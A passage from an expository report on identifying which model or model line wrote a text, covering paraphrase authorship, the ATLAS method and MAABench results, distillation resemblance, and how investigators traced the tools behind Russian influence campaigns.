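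Attribution across languages remains difficult even with long texts. The machine-written books collected by Greco and colleagues average about 59,000 words, yet methods based on word sequences scored close to zero between most pairs of languages, partly because low-confidence answers counted as misses. A fine-tuned multilingual model kept some of its ability, but how much depended on the language pair, and it did worst when transferring to Chinese.

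### Whose text a paraphrase is

So far, the right answer has been the model that first composed the text. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) questioned that choice in *A Ship of Theseus*, named after the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once all its planks have been replaced one by one. To apply the puzzle to wording, they took texts by people and six models, including ChatGPT and PaLM 2, and had four programs paraphrase each text three times in a row. ChatGPT and PaLM 2 also served as paraphrasers, alongside Dipper and Pegasus, which can only paraphrase.

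The classifiers were trained only on unparaphrased texts. The table gives the macro-F1 of a fine-tuned BERT when the original author still counts as the right answer.

| Paraphraser | Before | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Dipper | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

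Most of the loss came with the first pass, which also changed the style of the texts the most, while their content stayed much closer to the original. As with repeated translation, a second pass by the same program has less to change.

When ChatGPT or PaLM 2 paraphrased a text, BERT usually attributed it to the paraphraser. One paraphrase by ChatGPT lowered the F1 by an average of 57.1% when Tripto and colleagues counted the original author as the right answer, but by only 6.9% when they counted the paraphraser. BERT's errors on texts paraphrased by Dipper or Pegasus were spread more evenly over the seven candidates. Neither program was among those candidates, so BERT could not have attributed the texts to the paraphraser even if it had detected the change of style.

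Tripto and colleagues found two conventions in earlier research for deciding who wrote a paraphrased text. Some studies treat a detector as weak if paraphrasing stops it from identifying the original source, which assumes that the source is still the author. Others have a chatbot paraphrase human texts to build collections of "AI-generated" text, which assumes that the chatbot becomes the author. The choice can reverse a result. On news paraphrased by ChatGPT, one detector scored 0.83 when the label was the original author and 0.60 when it was the paraphraser. On informal explanations from Reddit, it scored 0.51 with the original author as the label and 0.88 with the paraphraser.

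A higher score does not make a label correct, however. It shows that the classifier responded more to the wording than to the content. Tripto and colleagues argue that the right label depends on why someone is asking:

- For plagiarism and credit, ideas matter most, so the original author should remain the author.
- For detecting machine text, the wording matters most, so a substantial paraphrase should change the label to the paraphraser.
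- If paraphrasing with a chatbot becomes as ordinary as correcting grammar, both could share the credit.

They also apply the plagiarism argument to copyright, citing the legal distinction between ideas and their expression. That distinction arguably supports the opposite conclusion, since copyright protects expression but not ideas. The argument fits academic plagiarism rules better because they usually cover ideas too.

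When a text has been paraphrased, blame for its errors is harder to assign than credit for writing it. If a paraphrased article contains an invented quotation, the model that wrote the article is probably at fault, but the paraphraser could have introduced the error. Finding out which one did would require knowing about both the model and the paraphraser.

### A label in two parts

A single label can identify either the model that composed a text or the last tool that reworded or translated it, but not both. Recording the two separately would be clearer.

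| How the text came about | Writer | Last tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude generated it | Claude | Claude, free generation |
| Claude generated it and GPT-4o mini paraphrased it | Claude | GPT-4o mini, paraphrase |
| A person wrote it and Google translated it | Person | Google, translation |
| Claude generated it and Google translated it | Claude | Google, translation |

The generator family describes only what the last tool did, but a specific model can appear in either column. A single answer such as "translation" or "Claude" therefore fills in only part of a row.

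RACE, the detector of Li and colleagues, already classifies a text's writer and rewriter separately, but only as human or machine. Naming specific models would create many combinations. The collection of Tripto and colleagues, for example, has seven writers and five possibilities for the last tool (four paraphrasers or none), which makes 35 combined labels. Separate classifiers for writers and tools would need only seven and five labels, and researchers could score each classifier on its own. The collection contains the information needed to train both, although the study did not do so.

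When the candidates are all chatbots, it may be harder to identify which one last rewrote a text than which one wrote a text from scratch. When Modarres and colleagues had eight models rewrite the same passages, their classifier identified the right model only 36% of the time, compared with 95% for arguments or advice and 88% for fiction. They had trained the classifier on other collections of prompts, so training it on rewritten passages might help.

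Suppose a classifier correctly identified the writer 91% of the time, as Sun and colleagues achieved for paraphrases, and the last tool used on the text 36% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would get both right for only about a third of texts (0.91 × 0.36 = 0.33). The classifier should therefore be able to answer "unknown" separately for the writer and the tool, so that it can still report good evidence about the writer when it is unsure about the tool.

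A two-part label also can't describe every text fully. If Claude writes an article, DeepSeek paraphrases it and Google translates the paraphrase, the label omits DeepSeek. It can even be unclear who wrote the text. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that "LLM-generated text" has no consistent definition, because people edit what models write and models subtly influence how people write. They recommend treating a detector's result as a reference point, not as decisive evidence.

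## Recognising model lines when new versions appear

A classifier that names exact versions goes out of date whenever a company releases a new one. If its labels include GPT-5 but not GPT-5.2, it cannot label a GPT-5.2 text correctly, whereas a classifier that names only the line can still label it "GPT". Many researchers now use line labels mainly for this reason, and they lose little information because classifiers often confuse versions of the same line anyway. But line labels only work if new versions write like the old ones. When Ko and colleagues tested this on five lines in 2026, their method's accuracy fell from 99.7% on familiar versions to 84.3% on newer ones.

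### Where the errors fell in AuTexTification

*Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023* (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with 36 teams. The organisers collected more than 160,000 texts in English and Spanish, including tweets, reviews, news, legal texts and how-to articles. One of the two tasks was to identify which of six models had written a machine-written text. The models were three sizes of the open model BLOOM and three of GPT, all now obsolete.

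The winning team combined five fine-tuned classifiers and reached a macro-F1 of 0.63 in English and 0.65 in Spanish, where guessing would give 0.17. The organisers' single fine-tuned classifier scored only slightly lower, at 0.60 and 0.61. *Machine-Generated Text Detection and Attribution* (Sarvazyan, 2023), a master's thesis by one of the organisers, includes the kind of confusion matrix that RuATD lacked. Each cell is the median over all the teams' entries. The table condenses the English results.

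| True model | Right model | Another model in the same line | Wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion parameters | 61% | 36% | 3% |
| BLOOM, 3 billion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| GPT babbage, 1 billion | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT curie, 6.7 billion | 45% | 48% | 8% |
| GPT text-davinci-003, 175 billion | 86% | 10% | 4% |

Overall, the answers named the right model for 58% of the texts and the right line for 93%. Having fewer labels explains only part of this rise, since kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also goes up, from about 0.49 to 0.86. About 84% of the wrong answers named another model from the right line, compared with 40% if the errors had been spread evenly.

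Sarvazyan then trained separate classifiers for line and size. The best had a macro-F1 of about 0.95 for telling BLOOM from GPT, but only about 0.70 for telling models of roughly 1 billion parameters from models of roughly 7 billion, where guessing would give 0.50. In a talk on this work, *Supervised Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2023), the researchers called naming individual models impractical, since more than 100 good open models already existed, and attributed the difficulty to size. Training may also matter. The easiest model to recognise, text-davinci-003, was by far the largest, but OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, which could have given it a distinctive style.

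Detectors that only had to separate human from machine text also did worse on model lines they had not been trained on. One detector, trained on English texts by people and by BLOOM, had a macro-F1 of 0.95 on BLOOM's texts and 0.78 on GPT's. A change in model size mattered less. The same kind of detector, trained with machine text from the smallest model in each line, scored 0.91 on text-davinci-003.

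### Proprietary and open models

Kumarage and Liu (2023), in *Neural Authorship Attribution*, tried an even coarser label, whether the source was a proprietary or an open model. They thought this could help profile the people behind a disinformation campaign, because using a proprietary model costs money, while running an open one may require expertise and suitable computers.

In one study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 1, Llama 2 and GPT-NeoX wrote news articles from 1,000 headlines. The best classifier combined RoBERTa with 60 stylometric features. It had an F1 of 0.99 both for the group containing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and for the group containing the three open models. Within the groups, its F1 was 0.95 for telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 apart and between 0.80 and 0.92 for the three open models.

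The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. Both proprietary models came from OpenAI, so the classifier may have learned to recognise OpenAI's models rather than proprietary models in general. When Llama 2 was the only open model, performance fell by an average of 7.4%. Kumarage and Liu found that its style was closer to GPT's than to that of the older open models, and they expected the two groups to become harder to tell apart as open models improved.

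The label also reveals less about the user than it did in 2023, because companies now run open models on their own machines and sell access to them. Ko and colleagues, for example, used such a service to query DeepSeek and Kimi. A campaign that uses an open model may therefore have no specialised computers.

### How ATLAS scores a text

ATLAS adapts one open model separately to each line and compares how well the resulting versions predict a text. Ko and colleagues froze the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and trained a small add-on for each line. Part of the add-on is shared across lines, and the rest is specific to each line. The trainable parameters make up only 0.33% of the model.

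An ordinary classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may be a superficial quirk of one version. ATLAS learns only to predict the writing of each model line, not to tell the lines apart. Ko and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that models trained this way rely less on shortcuts.

The score for line k on token t compares its probability with that of every rival line j:

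r(k, t) = product over all rivals j of min(p(k, t) / p(j, t), 1)

Because the score for each token is capped at 1, a line gets no extra credit for beating a rival by a wide margin, and doing badly on a token loses it at most one point. The method attributes the text to the line with the highest average score.

Suppose a text has three tokens, the last of them an unusual surname, and there are three candidate lines. The probabilities here are invented.

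| | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of token 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of token 2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Probability of token 3 | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.00006 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| Score on token 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score on token 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Score on token 3 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Average score | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

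Gemini's score on the second token, for instance, is 0.02/0.40 times 0.02/0.04, or 0.025. Entirely because of the surname, Claude assigns the whole text ten times the probability that GPT does, so a plain comparison of likelihoods would choose Claude. ATLAS chooses GPT, which predicted the other two tokens far better.

The full method also takes the square root, fourth root and eighth root of every token score, and averages these three sets of roots with the original scores. The roots make the cap less severe, so a very bad prediction counts for somewhat more than a fairly bad one. In the example, the final scores are 0.69 for GPT, 0.62 for Claude and 0.39 for Gemini.

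The cap mattered mainly for new versions. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training texts per line, it raised accuracy on new versions from 78.2% to 82.8% but changed results on familiar versions by less than one percentage point.

### Five lines with four versions each

To test ATLAS, Ko and colleagues built MAABench, which contains 228,520 machine-written and 35,443 human texts. It covers five model lines. They trained the classifiers on one version of each line and used the three later versions only for testing.

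| Line | Training version | Later versions, for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash |
| Mistral | Small 3 | Small 3.1, Small 3.2, Small (March 2026) |
| Llama | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 and 3.3, both 70 billion; Llama 4 Scout |

The training texts were news articles, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. Patents and forum questions appeared only in the tests, and for these the model was instructed in the system prompt to write as a patent specialist or a forum member. A "new kind of text" in this benchmark therefore means both a new subject and a new instruction.

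All five lines received the same prompts, which contained details such as a headline or a product's name and rating, but never the human text. The prompts asked for continuous prose and ruled out headings, lists and opening remarks. This removed most of the formatting that had helped classifiers in earlier studies. The researchers kept a prompt only if the answers from all five lines met the requirements, so no line could stand out by its choice of subject.

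### What a new version does to accuracy

The table gives the accuracy of ATLAS and of the best rival in each test. It also gives AUROC results for a simpler task on the same benchmark, telling human from machine text. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

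| Test texts | Naming the line, ATLAS | Naming the line, best rival | Human or machine, ATLAS (AUROC) | Human or machine, best detector not trained on MAABench (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar versions and kinds of text | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100% | 77.3% |
| New kinds of text | 98.0% | 95.3% | 99.96% | 82.3% |
| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% | 100% | 73.1% |
| Both new | 74.3% | 65.3% | 99.75% | 80.3% |
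| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

ATLAS's performance drops by about 2 percentage points on new kinds of text and by about 15 on new model versions. When both change, it drops by about 25 points, more than the two separate losses combined. Investigators will often face both changes at once, because the texts in a real case seldom match the training data in either respect.

Most of the errors came from the Gemini and GPT lines, whose newer versions ATLAS often mistook for Claude. On familiar kinds of text, it attributed 32.5% of the newer Gemini versions' texts and 13.7% of the newer GPT versions' texts to Claude. When the kind of text was also new, the shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. ATLAS still recognised more than 92% of Claude's own texts. The test contained equal numbers of texts from each line, so when both the versions and the kind of text were new, at most 57% of the texts that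 ATLAS attributed to Claude were actually Claude's.

The choice of versions may explain some of this. ATLAS learned Claude's style from Opus 4.6, a newer model than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have treated habits common to newer chatbots as signs of Claude. The later Claude versions in the test may also have changed less from Opus 4.6 than the later Gemini versions did from 2.5 Flash. A fairer test would use training text from versions released at about the same time.

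Accuracy also fell the further the test version was from the training version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4, so ATLAS would probably be less accurate on their current models unless it was retrained. Retraining needs relatively little data. With 1,000 texts per line, ATLAS was 98.7% accurate on familiar versions and 80.1% accurate on new ones, which is better than any rival achieved with about 30,000.

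#### Why detection held up

Confusing Gemini with Claude is an error in attribution but not in detection, since both are machines. A new version can therefore differ in style from earlier versions in its line and still be easy to distinguish from a person. In the hardest condition, ATLAS detected 97% of the machine texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

However, every detector that scored above 95% had trained on MAABench's own human and machine texts, and the tests contained no new lines. The drop from BLOOM to GPT in Sarvazyan's experiments suggests that new lines could be harder to detect than new versions. The low scores in the last column come from research methods, and don't mean that detectors always need training on matching data. Desai and colleagues found that the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and the chatbot Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written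 texts in a large collection of benchmarks, while flagging at most about one human text in 10,000.

#### When the exact version matters

Someone checking whether a company has secretly replaced one version of a model with another has to identify the version, not only the line. The text alone sometimes makes this possible with somewhat better than chance accuracy, as Modarres and colleagues found with pairs of Llama models. A record of how the model produced the text can help further. In *Every Step Counts*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. By analysing how the model's confidence changed at each step, they partly distinguished two versions with the same starting point and training settings, with an AUROC of 82% on mathematics problems and 65% on computer code. Outsiders who have only the text can't use this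 method.

### Tracing a student to its teacher

Like new versions, distillation can confuse a classifier of lines. In this common practice, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This can transfer the teacher's style as well as its abilities, so a student from one company may write like a model from another.

Ko and colleagues used ATLAS to measure this resemblance. They trained it only on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then applied it to six public student models whose makers had named the teacher. Each student wrote about 2,000 texts from MAABench's prompts.

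The scoring differed from ordinary ATLAS. For each text, the researchers measured how much each line's add-on improved the frozen model's predictions. They then compared this gain with the gains on texts by Mistral and Llama, which served as a neutral reference:

z = (gain − average gain on reference texts) / standard deviation of those gains

Suppose a text gains 0.30 from the GPT add-on and 0.35 from the Claude add-on. Reference texts gain 0.10 on average from the GPT add-on and 0.25 from the Claude add-on, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. The text's z-scores are then 2 for GPT and 1 for Claude, so the method attributes the text to GPT. The Claude add-on's larger gain is weaker evidence because that add-on improves predictions of almost any chatbot's writing.

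| Student's base model | Known teacher | Texts attributed to the teacher's line | Texts that no add-on predicted better than the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT | 93.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT | 87.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude | 92.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude | 76.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini | 76.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini | 63.3% | 1.5% |

The teacher's line received the largest share of texts for all six students. Random guessing would get all six right about once in 729 attempts. The two students built on Qwen3-8B are the most convincing pair, because they started from the same model and ended up resembling different teachers. The experiment doesn't include results for the base models before distillation, so we can't tell how much each model's style changed.

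Students resemble their teachers but aren't identical to them. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to tell teachers from students in three pairs of models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma lines. The classifiers were 75%, 99.6% and 78% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on examples from both models can thus often tell them apart, but one trained on the teacher's texts and not the student's is likely to attribute the student's texts to the teacher.

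### Deployed models that resemble GPT or Claude

Ko and colleagues then applied the same three-way test to widely used models with no publicly known teacher. The table shows how the test divided each model's texts.

| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 28% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 64% | 5% |
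| GLM-5.2 | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Grok-4.7 | 92% | 8% | 0% |

Four Korean models also resembled GPT most, with between 59% and 73% of their texts.

These shares don't establish that DeepSeek distilled GPT or that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, distilled Claude, even though some are as high as those of the known students. The test picks whichever of three lines a text resembles most, so one line must come first even if the model has no connection with any of them. Two companies can also arrive at a similar style without either copying the other, for example by training on the same public data. That data now contains a great deal of chatbot text, so a developer's model could pick up GPT's habits without the developer ever querying GPT.

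The test checks for unrelated models by measuring the share of texts that no add-on predicted better than the frozen model. This share was 68% for Falcon3-7B and 75% for Granite-3.0-8B, which have no reported distillation from the three lines, and at most 0.4% for the seven deployed DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models in the full test. The gap could come from a connection between the deployed models and the three lines, but Falcon3 and Granite are also older and much smaller, so it may reflect a general difference between older and newer chatbots. The share is also a poor measure of distillation, because it was 30% for one of GPT's known students, far higher than for any of the deployed models.

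ATLAS's errors give another reason for caution. It attributed between a third and a half of the newer Gemini models' texts to Claude, which few people would take as proof that Google had trained Gemini on Claude's outputs. That was a five-way test with a different scoring rule, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model's text can strongly resemble Claude's even when no such training has been established.

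Ko and colleagues therefore present these results as exploratory and claim only a resemblance. Evidence for distillation would have to come from other sources, such as a developer's account of its training data or records of unusually heavy use of the supposed teacher model.

The resemblance seems to be real, since it also appeared with a quite different method. When Desai and colleagues simply asked chatbots to name a text's source, the chatbots usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. The researchers suggest distillation as a possible reason the chatbots did so much worse on models from outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

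### Models missing from the list

This confusion makes closed sets particularly risky for naming model lines. A classifier whose list includes Claude but not Kimi would probably attribute most of Kimi's texts to Claude. Suppose it did so for 85% of them, as in the three-way test, and recognised 95% of Claude's own texts. In a collection with equal numbers of texts from both, nearly half of its "Claude" answers would be wrong.

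Adding the answer "none of these" would help only if the classifier had a reliable rule for when to use it. The check in the distillation test is one possible rule, but it would have rejected almost none of the texts by DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM or MiniMax, the kind of models likely to be missing from a list. Greco and colleagues had a similar problem with unfamiliar models in their collection of books. Removing the list doesn't solve the problem either, since the chatbots in Desai and colleagues' study were allowed to name any company and still mistook Kimi for Claude.

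A more practical remedy is to collect texts from the likely imitators and give each imitator its own label. Results from Modarres and colleagues' teacher-and-student pairs suggest that this can work, at least when the classifier has examples from both teacher and student. Developers have to repeat the process as new versions appear, because the lines a model resembles can change quickly. In the three-way test, the classifier divided DeepSeek-V3.2's texts among all three lines but assigned DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overwhelmingly to GPT. Ko and colleagues leave recognising entirely new lines, preferably without retraining the whole system, for future work.

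## Naming the tool behind texts from real influence campaigns

Investigators who have named the tool behind a real influence campaign have mostly relied on evidence other than writing style. They found instructions that the operators had published by accident, traced texts to their originals, or looked up the accounts that had generated the texts. This evidence can be much stronger than a classifier's output, but it often identifies only the kind of tool or only the specific model.

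### DCWeekly's switch from copying to rewriting

DCWeekly posed as an American news site. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operation used the site to spread false stories, such as one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts. Most of the site's articles were filler taken from other outlets to make it look genuine.

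Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied 22,889 articles that DCWeekly posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, they could trace every story to one of a few other websites, such as RT or The Gateway Pundit, and DCWeekly had copied it almost word for word. From that day on, searches for the wording found no matches. Many stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article published elsewhere on the same day. Some of the originals came from Russian state media, so the tool was translating as well as rewriting.

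A detector such as HERO has to infer rewriting from the finished text alone, whereas Wack and colleagues could compare the finished text with the original. The comparison doesn't rule out a human rewriter, but other evidence makes one very unlikely. The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and some articles included text from a language model about the article itself, such as a note that it "favors Republicans and Trump".

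The evidence for the specific model is weaker. Wack and colleagues name GPT-3 because one article from the first day included a note that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". OpenAI is a plausible source, but the version is less certain, because models' statements about their own version are often wrong and OpenAI had already released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The note also included a disclaimer that the article's views were not necessarily those of Fox News, as though Fox had published it, which makes the note a doubtful record of how the text was produced.

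Other notes showed that a model had scored possible source articles for importance, which no analysis of style could have revealed. It gave 75 to a Fox News story about the US tax agency, and the operators presumably used these scores to choose what to republish.

### CopyCop's OpenAI and Llama models

The security company Recorded Future tracks a network of fake news sites that it calls CopyCop. The network has technical links to DCWeekly, and the company attributes at least part of it to the same man, John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), the network had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, not counting DCWeekly's.

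More than 90 articles on one site contained the same instruction to rewrite a text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". All of them drew on the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde. The analysts also used pictures to find original articles. Some image files had Cyrillic names that matched headlines in the Russian newspaper Gazeta, and when a picture came from a major news site, the text almost always came from the same article. A classifier limited to "translation" or "paraphrase" could not have described these texts fully, because the model had translated them and changed their slant.

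Recorded Future concluded that the network was "very likely" using an OpenAI model, citing the instructions and other markers in the articles. One marker was the phrase "an AI language model", which is better evidence of a chatbot than of a particular company's model.

By the following year, the attribution had changed. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes more than 300 new websites and traces the articles to "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, which other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. The analysts were less confident in their more specific claims.

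| Claim | Main evidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrote the articles | Notes left in the published text | "Almost certainly" |
| The model ran on the operators' own servers | Dougan's statements, a chatbot login page on a server linked to Dougan, and a script visible in a television interview | "Very likely" |
| It was an uncensored Llama 3 | Dougan's mention of an uncensored Llama, and a note giving January 2023 as the limit of the model's knowledge | "Likely" |
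| It was one of two named versions | These were the most popular uncensored versions | "Likely" in one place, "potentially" in another |

The last step is the weakest. A version's popularity indicates what an operator might download, but it isn't evidence about these articles. Recorded Future also wavers between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the date in the note is two months earlier than the date the company gives for Llama 3.1.

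A U.S. Treasury sanctions announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, separately supports the claim about the servers. It states that Russian military intelligence helped pay for a server that hosted the campaign's AI tools and for the rent of the apartment where the server stood. The announcement doesn't name a model.

### What a provider can see

A company that runs a model as an online service can check which account generated a text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. One user generated seven tweets with a single request. OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts.

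An outside analyst would have seen six short posts with no obvious connection, and even a perfect classifier could only have shown that the same model wrote them all. OpenAI could see from its records that one user had requested them together. It could also see that the network's users mostly wrote their instructions in Russian, and that this user had asked for help with plans for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a separate case in which operators used ChatGPT to write and polish their internal work reports.

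Account records also have gaps. OpenAI could not establish how the comments got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them, and it found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the plans. Its records cover only its own models, and some of the same accounts posted texts from elsewhere. Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on influence operations, and the reports mentioned other AI models that the operators ran locally. A campaign can therefore involve several models, so correctly naming one may explain only part of its output.

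OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a campaign that promoted the "International Burke Institute", which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI traced social media posts about the institute to ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia, but found that its models had not generated the articles on the institute's website. In a sample of 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

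Some other articles appeared to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One referred to Germany's "traffic-light coalition" as "the Svetofor coalition", and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". The word is good evidence of a Slavic original but weaker evidence of machine translation, since a careless human translator could also have left it in. It doesn't help identify the translation program.

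For both of these Russian campaigns, OpenAI named ChatGPT as the source of the posts but did not say which version had written them.

### What a classifier's verdict is worth

Without leaked notes, matching originals or account records, an analyst may have to rely on a classifier. Suppose it labels 1,000 posts, 600 from model lines on its list and 400 from other sources, and gets 84% of the 600 right, as ATLAS did on new versions. If it must always choose a line from its list, it gets all 400 of the others wrong, so only 504 of its 1,000 verdicts, about 50%, are right.

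Allowing the answer "none of these" may help, depending on how many of the 400 it catches. Ko and colleagues' check for unrelated models rejected 68% and 75% of the texts by two older models, but at most 0.4% of those by seven widely used ones. The table uses rejection rates of 70% and 0.4%. It also assumes that the rule withholds 50 of the 504 right answers and 36 of the 96 wrong ones.

| | Must choose | Rejects 70% of unlisted sources | Rejects 0.4% of unlisted sources |
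|---|---|---|---|
| Right line named | 504 | 454 | 454 |
| Wrong line named, source on the list | 96 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong line named, source not on the list | 400 | 120 | 398 |
| "None of these" | 0 | 366 | 88 |
| Share of named lines that are right | 50% | 72% | 50% |

In the middle column, the share of correct names rises to 72%, but 50 correct attributions are lost. The last column loses the same number, and its names are no more reliable than before. Even a rule that rejected all 400 unlisted posts and nothing else would raise the share only to 84%, because the classifier would still confuse the lines it knows.

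The reliability of an attribution also depends on which line the classifier picks. Suppose the list has five lines with 120 posts each, and the classifier's 96 errors on them are spread evenly. Suppose also that it must always pick a listed line, and that it attributes half of the 400 unlisted posts to Claude and half to GPT. It would then answer "Claude" 320 times and be right just under a third of the time. It would answer "Mistral" 120 times and be right 84% of the time. The even split between Claude and GPT is invented, but Desai and colleagues found that their three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude.

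Collecting more posts from a campaign corrects some errors, but not those that arise when the true source is missing from the classifier's list. If all the posts come from one model line on the list and the classifier's errors are independent, the most common answer among 100 posts will almost certainly be right. But if Kimi K3 wrote them all, about 89 of the 100 answers will be "Claude". Agreement among the answers is some evidence that the posts have a common source, but it doesn't confirm that the classifier has named the right one.

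A chatbot detector's explanation of its answer can sometimes reveal a bad guess. When the detectors attributed an open model's text to Claude, they usually cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing, so Desai and colleagues think the detectors chose Claude because the name was familiar. This check fails for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 because the detectors found the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's.

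### What each answer is good for

An attribution that is right only half the time can still give a provider a useful lead, because the provider can search its records for the published text and drop the matter if nothing matches. OpenAI began one of its investigations after a lead from Meta, though it does not say what the lead was based on. Such a lead only needs to identify the company. The exact model version would add little, and in the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

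A provider that confirms a match can ban the account, but the operation may continue. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some users move to open models after its safeguards or enforcement hindered them. Those cases involved surveillance rather than influence campaigns, and it isn't clear that a ban prompted CopyCop's apparent move from OpenAI's models to Llama. Dougan's public complaint was that Western models were biased against Russian views.

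If the operators run an open model themselves, its developer has no account to close. Knowing that the model is Llama is then of little practical use to Meta, and it matters more to identify the server and the people paying for it. The U.S. Treasury could sanction the Moscow organisation that built the server without identifying the model.

A moderator may need to know only the kind of tool, because it suggests what to check next. If an article seems to be a translation or a rewrite, the moderator can look for the original and see what has changed, as the investigators of DCWeekly and CopyCop did. A freely generated comment has no original, so the moderator would do better to look for similar comments from other accounts. Moderators should still check for plagiarism and false identities. Most of the Burke Institute articles that OpenAI sampled were copies, so a search for machine-written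 text would probably have missed them.

An accusation against a person requires stronger evidence than either of these uses. The writer who went on to win the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced an accusation that May of having relied on AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The accusation failed, but Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was "just a few months early", because the best chatbots now match specialised detectors.

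Their results support this defence only for the question Granta asked, whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Chatbots were far less reliable at naming the company behind a text. Geng and Poibeau's advice to treat a detector's result as a reference point therefore applies much more strongly when the result names a model.
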